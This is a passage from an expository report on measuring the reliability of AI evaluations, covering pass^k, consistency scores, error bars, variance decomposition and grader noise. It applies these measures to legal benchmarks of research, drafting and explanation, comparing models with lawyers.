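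The tester calculates these figures for each task and then averages them. Raising the overall success rate to the power k instead would give a pass^4 of 7 percent in all three rows of the table, when the true figures are 52, 33 and 7 percent.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt. A programmer can run four versions of a program and keep the one that passes its tests, but a lawyer with four conflicting answers about the controlling authority still has to do the research. If nobody will check the answers and every client needs a correct one, pass^k is more relevant.

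Rabanser and colleagues use a measure of outcome consistency that doesn't depend on a choice of k:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The score for a task is 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the measure is 1 minus four times the variance within tasks. It is 1 for the stable searches, 0.58 for the mixed ones and 0.002 for the erratic ones.

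Outcome consistency is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. A system that succeeds 98 percent of the time has little room to be inconsistent and can't score below 0.92. At a success rate of 52 percent, the score can be anything from 0.002 to 1. A rise in outcome consistency may therefore reflect better accuracy, so a tester who wants to know which system is steadier should compare systems with similar success rates.

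Small numbers of runs also inflate the score. A task that succeeds half the time has a true consistency of 0. But over two runs, the results will agree half the time by luck, giving a score of 1. The expected score is 0.5 with two runs and 0.2 with five, so a system tested twice per task will look steadier than an identical system tested five times.

Rabanser and colleagues measure sensitivity to wording by dividing accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and capping the result at 1. A fall from 80 to 72 percent gives 0.9. This ratio can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording makes ten tasks fail and ten others succeed, the ratio is 1, even though twenty customers would have received a different result. Comparing the results task by task would reveal these changes.

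### What one run per task leaves out

With one run per task, the firm can't tell stable search results from erratic ones, just as it couldn't tell assistant B from assistant C. The total variance is 0.2496 in both cases, and the firm can't separate the variation between tasks from the variation between runs of the same task. The formula for outcome consistency gives every task a perfect score, because there is no second run to compare with the first.

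A second run is enough for a rough estimate of the variance within tasks, which is half the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree. The runs agree on all 100 tasks if the assistant is stable and on about 50 if it is erratic, since the chance of two successes or two failures is then 0.52² + 0.48². The firm has to compare the runs task by task, because about half of the individual results may have changed even if the totals are 52 and 53.

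The repeated runs must also let conditions vary as they do in real use. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists sampling, hardware, and randomness in the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation. If the firm reuses the first run's search results in the second, it will miss any variation that comes from retrieving different documents.

A repeated run may return a saved copy of an earlier response instead of a new one. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of model judges, Anand (2026) requested several gradings of each answer. At first, 99.8 percent of the repeats were identical to the original because the service relaying the requests was returning saved copies. Without a check of the response identifiers, the judges would have appeared almost perfectly consistent.

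### Error bars

The firm usually cares more about future searches than the 100 in the test, and another 100 would give a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates how much the score typically varies between such samples. For a score p on n independent tasks, each run once, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 5 percentage points for the search score. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from 42 to 62 percent.

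If the tester runs each task K times and averages the results, Miller's formula becomes:

standard error = √[(variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / n]

Repeating each task therefore reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs. With four runs per task, the standard error falls from 5 points to 2.5 if the searches are erratic, but stays at 5 if they are stable. In the stable case, only testing more tasks would tell us more about future searches. Miller warns against treating all 400 results as independent, which would give a standard error of 2.5 points in both cases.

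A similar mistake arises when several questions share a document. Suppose the 100 search questions came from 20 case files, with five questions on each. An assistant that misreads a file may get all five questions wrong, so the test contains less information than 100 separate questions would. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this:

clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1/n²) × the sum, over every ordered pair of questions in the same group, of (first score − average) × (second score − average)

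The extra term is positive when answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. If the five questions on each file always had the same result, the test would in effect contain 20 questions, and the standard error would be 11 points instead of 5. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one.

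When the firm compares two assistants, it should give both the same tasks and look at the difference on each task. Hard tasks tend to lower both scores, so much of the noise cancels out. Wang calculates the benefit for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each score about 50 percent and the tester compares only their overall scores from single runs, the difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the results and averaging repeated answers would lower that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired and clustered comparisons to any number of models.

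These formulas can fail on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using them with fewer than a few hundred tasks. For example, if an assistant succeeds on all of 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the firm could be certain of success on every future task. But an assistant with a true success rate of 86 percent would pass all 20 about one time in twenty.

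### The jaggedness index

A score of 52 percent on search looks like a weakness, but lawyers may find the same searches hard. Morris and colleagues propose an index of jaggedness that takes the human pattern into account. It begins by converting each score to a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

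They then clip the z-scores, for example by replacing anything above 3 with 3 and anything below −3 with −3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. It is zero if the model's z-score relative to people is the same on every task.

The worked example uses two Google models and two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41 percent against a human average of 64.2 and a standard deviation of 22.8, a z-score of −1.02. The index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores, which for two tests is half the distance between them, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, which give an index of 0.91. The newer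 model did better on both tests but improved much more on the puzzles, so its profile was smoother.

For the law firm, the index can differ greatly from the standard deviation of the raw scores. If lawyers average 95 percent on the explanation tasks, 85 on drafting and 45 on search, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each, the uneven assistant's z-scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Its index is only 0.16 because the lawyers are also weak at search. If lawyers instead averaged 80 percent in every family, its index would be 2.0.

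One objection is that the index depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose a tester used nine mathematics tests and one puzzle test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same z-scores as before, 1.99 on each mathematics test and −1.02 on the puzzles. Its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90 even though the model had not changed. That drop is as large as the reported improvement between the two generations.

Morris and colleagues recognise that the choice matters and suggest three kinds of list, based on cognitive abilities, practical skills or actual use, but none settles the question. Lists of cognitive abilities have a manageable ten to twenty categories, but a high score on one may not predict useful work. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret, but one European list has about 14,000 entries, and any short selection from it is partly arbitrary.

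The choice of human baseline matters just as much. In the worked example, the mathematics baseline is an expert average, while the puzzle baseline is an average for people in general. Most adults would solve very few AIME problems, so a general baseline would probably raise both models' mathematics scores to the limit of 3. The indices would then be 2.01 and 1.26. Both models would look much more jagged, though the newer one would still be smoother.

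The tests can also make a model look smoother. A perfect AIME score gives a z-score of only 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could have gained at most 0.51 on mathematics. Its successor gained 1.49 on the puzzles, so its profile would have looked smoother even if its mathematical ability had improved enormously. As models approach full marks on more tests, the index may fall only because those tests can no longer measure improvement.

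These objections are serious if someone treats the index as a fixed property of a model. They matter less for comparisons that use the same tasks and the same human baseline, provided scores are not already near the maximum. The index also does not measure stability, because it uses one score per task. The firm would need pass^k or a similar measure for that.

### Dividing variance among several sources

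Scores can vary with the scaffold and the grader as well as the task and the run. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, divides the variance among all such sources. In a school examination, it separates differences between pupils from differences between examiners. It can also divide the variance in a test of AI systems among tasks, models, scaffolds, graders and runs.

It also measures interactions, which are effects of particular combinations. If every model scores ten points higher with a certain scaffold, that is a scaffold effect and leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. If only one model benefits, that is an interaction, and the ranking may change. The analyst decides which differences the test is supposed to detect and counts them as signal. Anything else that could change the ranking is noise:

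ranking reliability = signal / (signal + noise)

The result ranges from 0 to 1. Averaging over more tasks, scaffolds or graders reduces the noise from that source, so the formula can predict which additions to a test would help most.

Kishore (2026) illustrates this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* with simulated grades for 120 students' written requests to a professor for more time. Real differences between the requests, the signal, have a variance of 1.089. Noise adds 0.154 from model judges that rank the requests differently, 0.052 from the wording of the grading instructions, 0.072 from combinations of judge and wording, and 0.108 from repeated runs, which brings the total variance to 1.475. One grading by one judge therefore has a reliability of 1.089/1.475, or 0.74.

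Running that judge five times reduces only the 0.108 and raises reliability to 0.78. Four gradings, from two judges with two wordings each, raise it to 0.88. Yet repeated runs of a single judge had an agreement of about 0.93, and from that figure alone you would have thought there was hardly any noise to remove.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents (standard sets of test tasks). The main results come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with nearly 30,000 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. The other 13 benchmarks, from a smaller collection called the Harbor Index, served as a check.

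The nine benchmarks ranked complete systems well, with reliabilities from 0.94 to 0.99, but were much less dependable for ranking the underlying models, with reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.84. Another scaffold might favor another model, so someone who wants to know which model is best has to treat the scaffold as a source of noise. A firm buying a finished system can treat the scaffold as part of the product.

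Adding tasks doesn't remove this noise. For a single benchmark, the formula is:

model-ranking reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models, MT the variance from the interaction of models with tasks, MS the variance from the interaction of models with scaffolds, and R the remaining variance. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, MT/t and R/(t × s) shrink toward zero, but MS/s stays the same. Hardy and colleagues calculated that unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of any of the nine benchmarks by at most about 0.10. Reliability would rise most on a test of airline customer service, from 0.57 to 0.67. On a web-browsing test, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

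Drawing tasks from different benchmarks helps more if the aim is to rank models on agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues project that the same total number of tasks would give a reliability of about 0.44 if they came from a single benchmark and 0.75 if they came from all nine. A model may happen to suit one benchmark, and such advantages average out when the tasks come from several. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, while about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost roughly $8,100 and still give a projected reliability of 0.71.

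These are projections from a statistical model, and they depend on which benchmarks are in the pool. Reliability fell most when Hardy and colleagues removed CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce scientific results and separates them unusually well. Adding a poor benchmark might do little to improve reliability.

A reliable ranking doesn't guarantee a reliable score. If one scaffold lowers every model's score by twenty points, the order stays the same, but a model may fall below a firm's minimum standard. In a separate analysis, scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and their reliability was close to zero on several.

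### Whether models find the same tasks hard

The interaction between models and tasks shows whether different models have different weak spots. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 percent of attempts at one task and 30 percent at another, while a second model scores 80 and 20. The second model is 10 points worse on both tasks, so there is no interaction. If it scored 30 and 90 instead, the two models would have the same average but opposite weaknesses, and the difference between them would be entirely interaction.

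In the main analysis by Hardy and colleagues, differences in difficulty between tasks in the same benchmark account for about 30 percent of the variance, and the interaction between models and tasks accounts for about 4 percent. This suggests that the same tasks are largely hard for different models. Wang found a similar pattern on tests of mathematics and programming, where models with similar overall scores also had similar results on individual questions. Wang considers this unsurprising because developers train these models on similar data with similar methods.

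The size of the interaction is uncertain. A simpler version of the analysis attributes 0.4 percent of the variance to it, but that method can push small effects to zero when the data are patchy. A method based on distances between results gives 24 percent. That method tends to assign unexplained variation to interactions, so Hardy and colleagues regard its figure as an upper limit. Even 24 percent is below the 30 percent for task difficulty in the main analysis, though the methods divide the variance differently.

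A small interaction can still matter when choosing a model, because overall differences between models account for slightly less of the variance than the interaction does, about 3 percent in the main analysis. The model that is better on average may therefore be worse at a particular task, though both will usually struggle with the same hard tasks. None of the nine benchmarks tests legal work, but if the pattern holds there, a law firm whose assistant fails at a certain kind of search can't assume that a rival model will succeed.

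Most combinations of task, model and scaffold appear only once in these data, so Hardy and colleagues couldn't separate run-to-run variation from inconsistent grading or three-way interactions.

### Noise from graders

Inconsistent grading can lower pass^k even when the assistant is stable. Suppose an assistant drafts an acceptable clause on every run, but a model judge rejects 10 percent of acceptable clauses at random. The measured pass^4 would be 66 percent (0.9^4) instead of 100 percent. The firm can detect this by having the judge grade one saved clause several times, since any change in the grade would then come from the judge.

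Repeated grading won't reveal a lasting preference. If a judge favors one assistant's style, it will probably do so on every run and every task. Anand measured such preferences by having nine model judges grade the output of 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times for each answer. With a single judge, reliability can't exceed the following limit, however many tasks the test contains:

maximum reliability = S / (S + SJ)

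S is the variance between systems, and SJ is the interaction of systems with judges. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the limit was 0.60 with all nine judges, who included an outdated one and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with only the six current judges. On the other three sets of tasks, it was between 0.83 and 0.93 with the current judges. A single judge may be good enough for some tests, but a firm has to measure the disagreement between judges to find out.

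Grader noise can hide real improvements or create false ones. With 30 tasks, one grading per answer and a judge from the full panel of nine, Anand could rule out noise with 95 percent confidence only when two systems differed by at least 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the task set. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points.

Better grading instructions can help more than extra judges. On the same MT-Bench questions, reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 18 judges with a generic rubric, but only 3 with the benchmark's own instructions, a 1-to-10 scale and reference answers. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the single-judge limit to 0.99. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers who use this method should present each pair in both orders.

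Human grades also contain noise. In a matched comparison, Anand found that model judges repeated their own earlier grades more often than human experts did. But a judge can be consistently wrong, and several judges can share the same bias. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into simulated model judges. They still agreed well with one another and with the simulated human graders, and the bias showed only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human grades with answer length.

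## Graded tests of professional work

The law firm's scores for drafting, search and explanation were imaginary. Real scores come from tests graded by experts, or by a model whose grades had first been compared with experts' grades. Results across these tests consistently show that models often fail to find and cite the right legal authority. Results for drafting vary, partly because some tests are graded more strictly than others. In one test the best tools did better than the average experienced lawyer, while in another the best model completed about a quarter of the tasks.

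### Legal research without partial credit

Legal Research Bench, whose scaffold and yes-or-no rubrics appeared earlier, contains 413 questions about US law. Drozdov and colleagues recruited 15 practising attorneys to write and review them. Each question took about four hours of attorneys' time and used invented facts so that a model couldn't remember the answer. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 answered every question once, with up to three hours for each.

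The main score is the all-pass rate, the share of answers that meet every criterion in the rubric. An answer also fails if a link in it is invalid or doesn't lead to the authority claimed. A second score gives partial credit, with each criterion worth one, two or three points. The table shows five of the thirteen models.

| Model | All-pass rate | Partial credit | All-pass rate without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
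| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

The rubrics contain 9.4 criteria on average. If Claude Opus 4.8 had an independent 85.4 percent chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all of them about 23 percent of the time (0.854^9.4). It actually met all of them almost twice as often, which suggests that its misses cluster, with several in some answers and none in others.

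The calculation is approximate. Partial credit gives more weight to important criteria, so 85.4 percent isn't exactly the share of criteria met. The rubrics also range from 1 to 31 criteria, and short ones are much easier to pass in full. If half the questions had 4 criteria and half had 15, independent errors would give an all-pass rate of 31 percent. That is still well below 42.9 percent, so differences in rubric length probably explain only part of the gap.

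The models often missed important criteria. Across all the models, about 41 percent of failures involved a three-point criterion, the level the attorneys used for the central legal conclusion. In many of the other failures, the answer lacked a required statute or controlling case. In a further 4.3 percent of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed the source check.

On the refrigerated trailer question, which had 12 criteria, three models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never used the court decision search and earned 76 percent of the points. Kimi made 174 tool calls and Opus made 38. Across the whole test, models that searched more or cost more were also not reliably more accurate.

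### Which questions go wrong

The all-pass rate across the thirteen models averaged 44.2 percent in health law, 32.2 percent in administrative and regulatory law, and 14.9 percent in family law. Most other areas were in the low to mid 20s. Drozdov and colleagues also found that models passed 41.8 percent of questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2 percent of those with thirteen or more. The rates for each area are not adjusted for the number of criteria, so longer rubrics may account for some of the difference between health and family law.

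All thirteen models did worse on questions that required reconciling several sources, such as comparing two states' rules or deciding which of two inconsistent precedents prevails. The models passed 20.4 percent of these questions and 29.9 percent of the rest. Longer rubrics don't explain the gap, since the rubrics for these questions were slightly shorter than average. After adjusting for rubric length, number of sources and area of law, the odds of passing were about a third lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 52 percent lower.

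Models passed 28.7 percent of questions that depended on whether a rule was still valid, slightly above the overall rate of 27.2 percent and better than the mistake about *Casey* might suggest. Models that can look up the current law seem to handle a single overruled case better than two conflicting authorities.

Without tools, the all-pass rate fell by 22.5 percentage points on average, and by 34 for Claude Opus 4.8. That model still earned 63 percent of the available points, so it evidently got a good deal of the law right but could rarely give a complete answer with sources. The models had to reply in a single step in this version of the test, which may also have lowered their accuracy somewhat.

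The models largely failed on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Opus failed, so their results differed on 91. If their failures had been unrelated, their results would have differed on about 200. A firm that sent Opus's failed questions to GPT-5.5 would get some correct answers, but far fewer than if the models' failures were unrelated.

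### Newer models

The live leaderboard that Drozdov and colleagues maintain listed 91 models on November 5, 2026. Its scores were all multiples of 1/208, so it evidently uses the 208 questions in the test set, about half of the full collection of 413. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.8 percent, close to its result on the full collection. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8 percent.

Gemini passed 116 questions, one more than Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each did. The costs of those three models differed much more, at $0.59 per question for Muse Spark, $6.76 for Opus and $23.06 for Fable.

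Scores still differ between areas of law. The listed models average 48.8 percent in health law and 15.9 percent in family law. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 70 percent in health law and 45 percent in family law, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 80 and 14 percent. The test has only 22 family law questions, of which Gemini 4 Carbon answered ten correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol three. Even so, a firm that handles divorces would learn little from GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score of 48 percent.

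### Whether the judge agrees with attorneys

GPT-5.4 graded all the answers in Legal Research Bench. Drozdov and colleagues chose it after comparing its grades with those of three attorneys on 341 rubric items from 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4 percent of the items, while pairs of attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4 percent.

This doesn't mean that the judge was better than an attorney, because the majority view of three attorneys is a steadier standard than the view of one colleague. If pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4 percent of items, then all three agreed on about 75 percent, and two outvoted the third on the rest. The average attorney sided with the majority about 92 percent of the time, though that figure is somewhat inflated because each attorney's own vote helped form the majority.

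GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6 percent of items and wrongly failed 7.0 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another candidate for judge, had about the same overall agreement but was stricter, wrongly passing 2.9 percent and wrongly failing 9.7 percent. Drozdov and colleagues preferred GPT-5.4 because its errors were more balanced and a single wrong mark can fail a whole answer. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 39 of 45 complete answers.

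They also conclude that no judge was lenient toward models from its own maker, because each judge agreed with the attorneys least often about those models. This is weak evidence, since a lenient judge would also disagree with the attorneys more often. Whether the judges rated those models more favorably than the attorneys did would be better evidence.

Another legal test shows why this kind of checking matters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded models' answers to a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It gave every answer a higher mark than the official committee did. It gave Claude's work 90 points and that of another model, Bielik, 85, although the committee had found Bielik's work much worse than Claude's.

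Experts may also disagree about a grade. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer about partnership liability to which human graders gave 0, 3 and 4 points and three model judges gave 4, 4 and 5.5. The models were more generous, but two of them would have seemed exactly right if compared only with the human who gave 4 points.

### Earlier comparisons of research tools

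The test by Magesh and colleagues that produced the *Casey* example found that the commercial research tools of 2024 hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, according to a summary by Drozdov and colleagues. Subtracting these rates from 100 doesn't give figures comparable to all-pass rates, because a tool can omit a required case without stating anything false. The tools and the models behind them have also changed a great deal since then.

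Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) added a comparison with lawyers. Four products, Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, answered about 200 US legal research questions in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the grade, the authorities cited for 40 percent and presentation for 10 percent.

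The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. ChatGPT matched the specialist products on accuracy, at 80 percent, but the specialist products scored about six points higher for their sources. Because these scores include partial credit, the closest equivalent in Legal Research Bench is Claude Opus 4.8's score of 85.4 percent, though the questions and grading differ.

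Scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. Only ChatGPT did equally well on both kinds. With so few questions, these results would be weak evidence by themselves, but they resemble the later finding about conflicting authorities. The hardest of these questions was a survey of the law in all 50 states. Counsel Stack ran out of time, and Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct answers but didn't support them with adequate authorities.

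The comparison with lawyers depends partly on what the graders expected. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost points because they wrote briefly and left out elements of the reference answers. A client might have preferred the shorter answers. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types, mainly those that required context or judgment.

The choice of products also limits the result. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were all missing from the report. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, so the benchmark covers only products whose vendors agreed to appear.

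### Drafting

A September 2025 study of contract drafting supports the belief that models draft well. LawSites, a legal technology news site, reported that LegalBenchmarks.ai had given 30 tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with about ten years' experience. Automated scoring and expert reviewers checked whether each draft was factually accurate and legally adequate. The lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7 percent of the time, and the AI tools averaged 57 percent.

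The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced reliable drafts on 22 of 30 tasks (73.3 percent), and the best lawyer did so on 21 (70 percent). A difference of one draft doesn't show that the best tool drafts better than the best lawyer. The gap between the best and weakest tools was larger, since the weakest produced reliable drafts only 44 percent of the time.

The tools and the lawyers made different mistakes. One task required a 10 percent penalty clause, and every tool copied the figure correctly while a lawyer wrote 9 percent. When legal risk was high, specialist legal tools gave explicit warnings in 83 percent of drafts and general tools in 55 percent, but the lawyers gave none. In another task, which involved combining a template, a term sheet and emails, only the lawyer took the full company details from a screenshot. This fits the idea that missing or scattered client information causes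 more problems in drafting than the writing itself does.

*PLawBench* tested drafting with less tidy instructions. In its 40 drafting tasks, the model writes documents such as a plaintiff's complaint or a defendant's reply under Chinese law. It works from a client's rambling account, which includes irrelevant details, misused legal terms and unreasonable demands, and has to decide what belongs in the document. The benchmark also contains 60 consultations and 750 case analyses. The table shows the percentage of available points that four of the 24 models earned.

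| Model | Consultation | Case analysis overall | Statutes in case analysis | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 53.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.2 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 75.8 | 67.2 | 45.1 | 53.4 |

At least 21 of the 24 models scored lower on drafting than on case analysis. The two tasks have different rubrics, so the lower scores don't prove that drafting is harder, but they also don't support treating it as the safe choice.

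Drafts for plaintiffs usually scored lower than drafts for defendants. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, earned 56.5 percent on plaintiffs' drafts and 68.0 percent on defendants' drafts. A plaintiff's lawyer has to decide whom to sue, in which court and for what. Models often did whatever the client asked, even if the client had no right to bring the claim or had picked the wrong court, which could make even a well-written document useless.

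The case analyses allow a fairer comparison, because the graders scored each answer separately for its conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes. Every model scored lowest on statutes. Claude Opus 4.5 earned 83.6 percent for facts but only 53.6 percent for statutes, and no other model did better on statutes. The researchers examined the errors of six models more closely and found that five had cited old or repealed versions of the law.

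Gemini 3 Pro graded the answers, including its own. In a trial, its marks correlated with those of human experts at 0.81 for case analysis, 0.86 for consultations and 0.72 for drafting, where 1 would mean that the two sets of marks rose and fell exactly together. The drafting scores are therefore the least certain. Even with a high correlation, Gemini's marks could be too high overall.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in *ChJGBench*, a much larger drafting test. They gave nine models the background and the facts found by the court from 3,462 Chinese judgments issued between 2019 and 2024, and asked each model to write the court's reasoning and ruling. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two that specialise in law.

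To score the choice of statutes, the researchers compared the articles that the model cited with those in the real judgment:

F1 = 2 × articles in common / (articles the model cited + articles the court cited)

If the model cites four articles, the court cited five, and three are the same, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. In civil cases, Gemini 3 Pro had the best score for statutes, 0.595. Qwen3-Max had the best score for identifying the disputed issues, 0.826, but scored only 0.216 for citing the statutes that the court used to decide.

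Quality varied within a single document. In criminal cases, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.974 for naming the right charge, 0.746 for statutes and 0.611 for the size of the fine. A judge has some discretion over a fine, so a different amount may not be a mistake. For payments in administrative cases, no model scored above 0.441.

Scores for statutes were low partly because the researchers required an exact match, whereas a model judge could give credit for a disputed issue that was worded differently. A generated judgment might also get no credit for a suitable article that the court didn't cite. But strict matching can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored almost three times as high as Qwen3-Max, because both faced the same test.

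Hu and colleagues checked their AI judge, Qwen3-Plus, against human annotators using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for disputed issues and 0.70 for the court's reasoning. The judge extracted facts such as charges and amounts with 99.4 percent accuracy.

Finished documents look much less reliable when they must meet every criterion to pass than when they get credit for each criterion met. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results on 120 private tasks in which an agent reads a client's files and produces legal work as documents, spreadsheets or presentations. Gemini 4 Argon, the leader on November 19, 2026, met 96.3 percent of the criteria but completed only 27.1 percent of the tasks without a failure.

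Those two figures are compatible if the rubrics are long. If errors are independent, a system that meets 96.3 percent of criteria would meet every item on a rubric of about 35 items 27 percent of the time. If errors cluster here as they do in legal research, the rubrics are probably longer than that. A lawyer who sampled a few clauses from such a document would usually find nothing wrong.

Strong performance in legal research didn't carry over to the file-based tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had come within one question of the lead in research, but the later Claude Fable 5.2 completed just 5 percent of the file-based tasks and ranked 37th of 44. The two tests use different scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. Harvey, the legal AI company that created the file-based benchmark, also found that the leading model varied by type of work. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, GPT-5.5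 led in practice groups with more research, and Claude Opus 4.7 led in corporate work.

### Explanation

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison between AI and experts at explanation. Sixteen contracts professors from 14 US law schools wrote questions like those first-year students ask after class. The researchers selected 40 of these questions, ten each on cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical disputes, and the policy behind a rule.

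Each professor answered ten questions written by others, ideally in three minutes or less and without research. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that could retrieve passages from the course textbook, answered all 40. The models' answers were meant to be about 90 words long, to match the professors'. The professors then read anonymous answers in pairs and chose from each pair the one they would rather give to a student. They made 2,918 choices, some between the two models.

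Professors preferred a model's answer to a colleague's in 75.3 percent of comparisons, and every professor preferred the models overall. They flagged 3.5 percent of the models' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1 percent of their colleagues' answers. The share of answers flagged as harmful varied far more among professors than among models, ranging from 1 to almost 40 percent for individual professors.

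The type of question made little difference. Gemini won 77.2 percent of comparisons on cases and statutes and 74.2 percent on hypothetical disputes, where a student has to apply the law to new facts. That 3-point gap is much smaller than the one for research, in which health and family law differed by 29 points. But a win rate also depends on the opponent. If hypotheticals were harder for both the models and the professors, both could give worse answers without changing the win rate.

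A preference also doesn't show that an answer is correct. Both answers in a pair could be excellent, or both could contain the same mistake. The professors could not call a tie, and a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. When two or more of them saw the same pair, they agreed on average about 65 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the type of question. They agreed most on policy questions, although these are the least likely to have one right answer.

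Style may explain part of the result, since longer answers tended to win. But the models won more often than would be expected from the length, structure and other measurable style features of their answers. The time limit also helped the models. A professor with an hour and a library could presumably have written a better answer, but students who ask questions after class don't get answers prepared that way.

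Access to the textbook gave NotebookLM no advantage. Gemini outscored it even on questions that the textbook answered, although NotebookLM is largely built on Gemini. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training already covered basic contract law and that long extracts may have interfered with NotebookLM's answers. In legal research, by contrast, removing the tools made the results much worse. A first-year contracts question concerns doctrines that appear in many books, and a 90-word reply needs no verified citations.

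The professors judged only models from August 2025. The researchers found that Llama-4 Maverick predicted the professors' majority choice about as well as the most typical professor did, so they used it as a judge to extend the ranking. This model judge ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI model above the average professor. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and those from top-ranked law schools were overrepresented.

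### Comparing kinds of work

The 75 and 43 percent figures don't show that models are better at explanation than at research, because the tests grade answers differently. Suppose an answer meets criteria worth 40 of 50 points but also contains a seriously misleading statement. It would fail Legal Research Bench if it missed any requirement. Ordinary partial credit would give it 80 percent. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of 649 Chinese legal questions, deducts up to ten points for an incorrect or unsafe statement, so the answer might get 60 percent. A professor might still prefer it to a worse answer.

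The same model can seem expert on one legal test and unreliable on another. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 88.5 percent on Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard, which covers short tasks that need only one reply. It scores 55.3 percent on Legal Research Bench, which, unlike LegalBench, requires the model to find its own sources and include everything that matters.

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025), an early study, avoided some of this difficulty by using one dispute and one set of graders for five kinds of work. The dispute involved a restaurant customer who found an insect in her drink. Five models from April 2024 (GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5, Claude 3, Gemini and Llama 2) and a lawyer with one year of experience each had to summarise the case, draft a complaint, advise the client, find precedents and write a judgment. The lawyer had six hours for each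 task. Fifty law students rated the results from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness, without knowing that one set came from a person.

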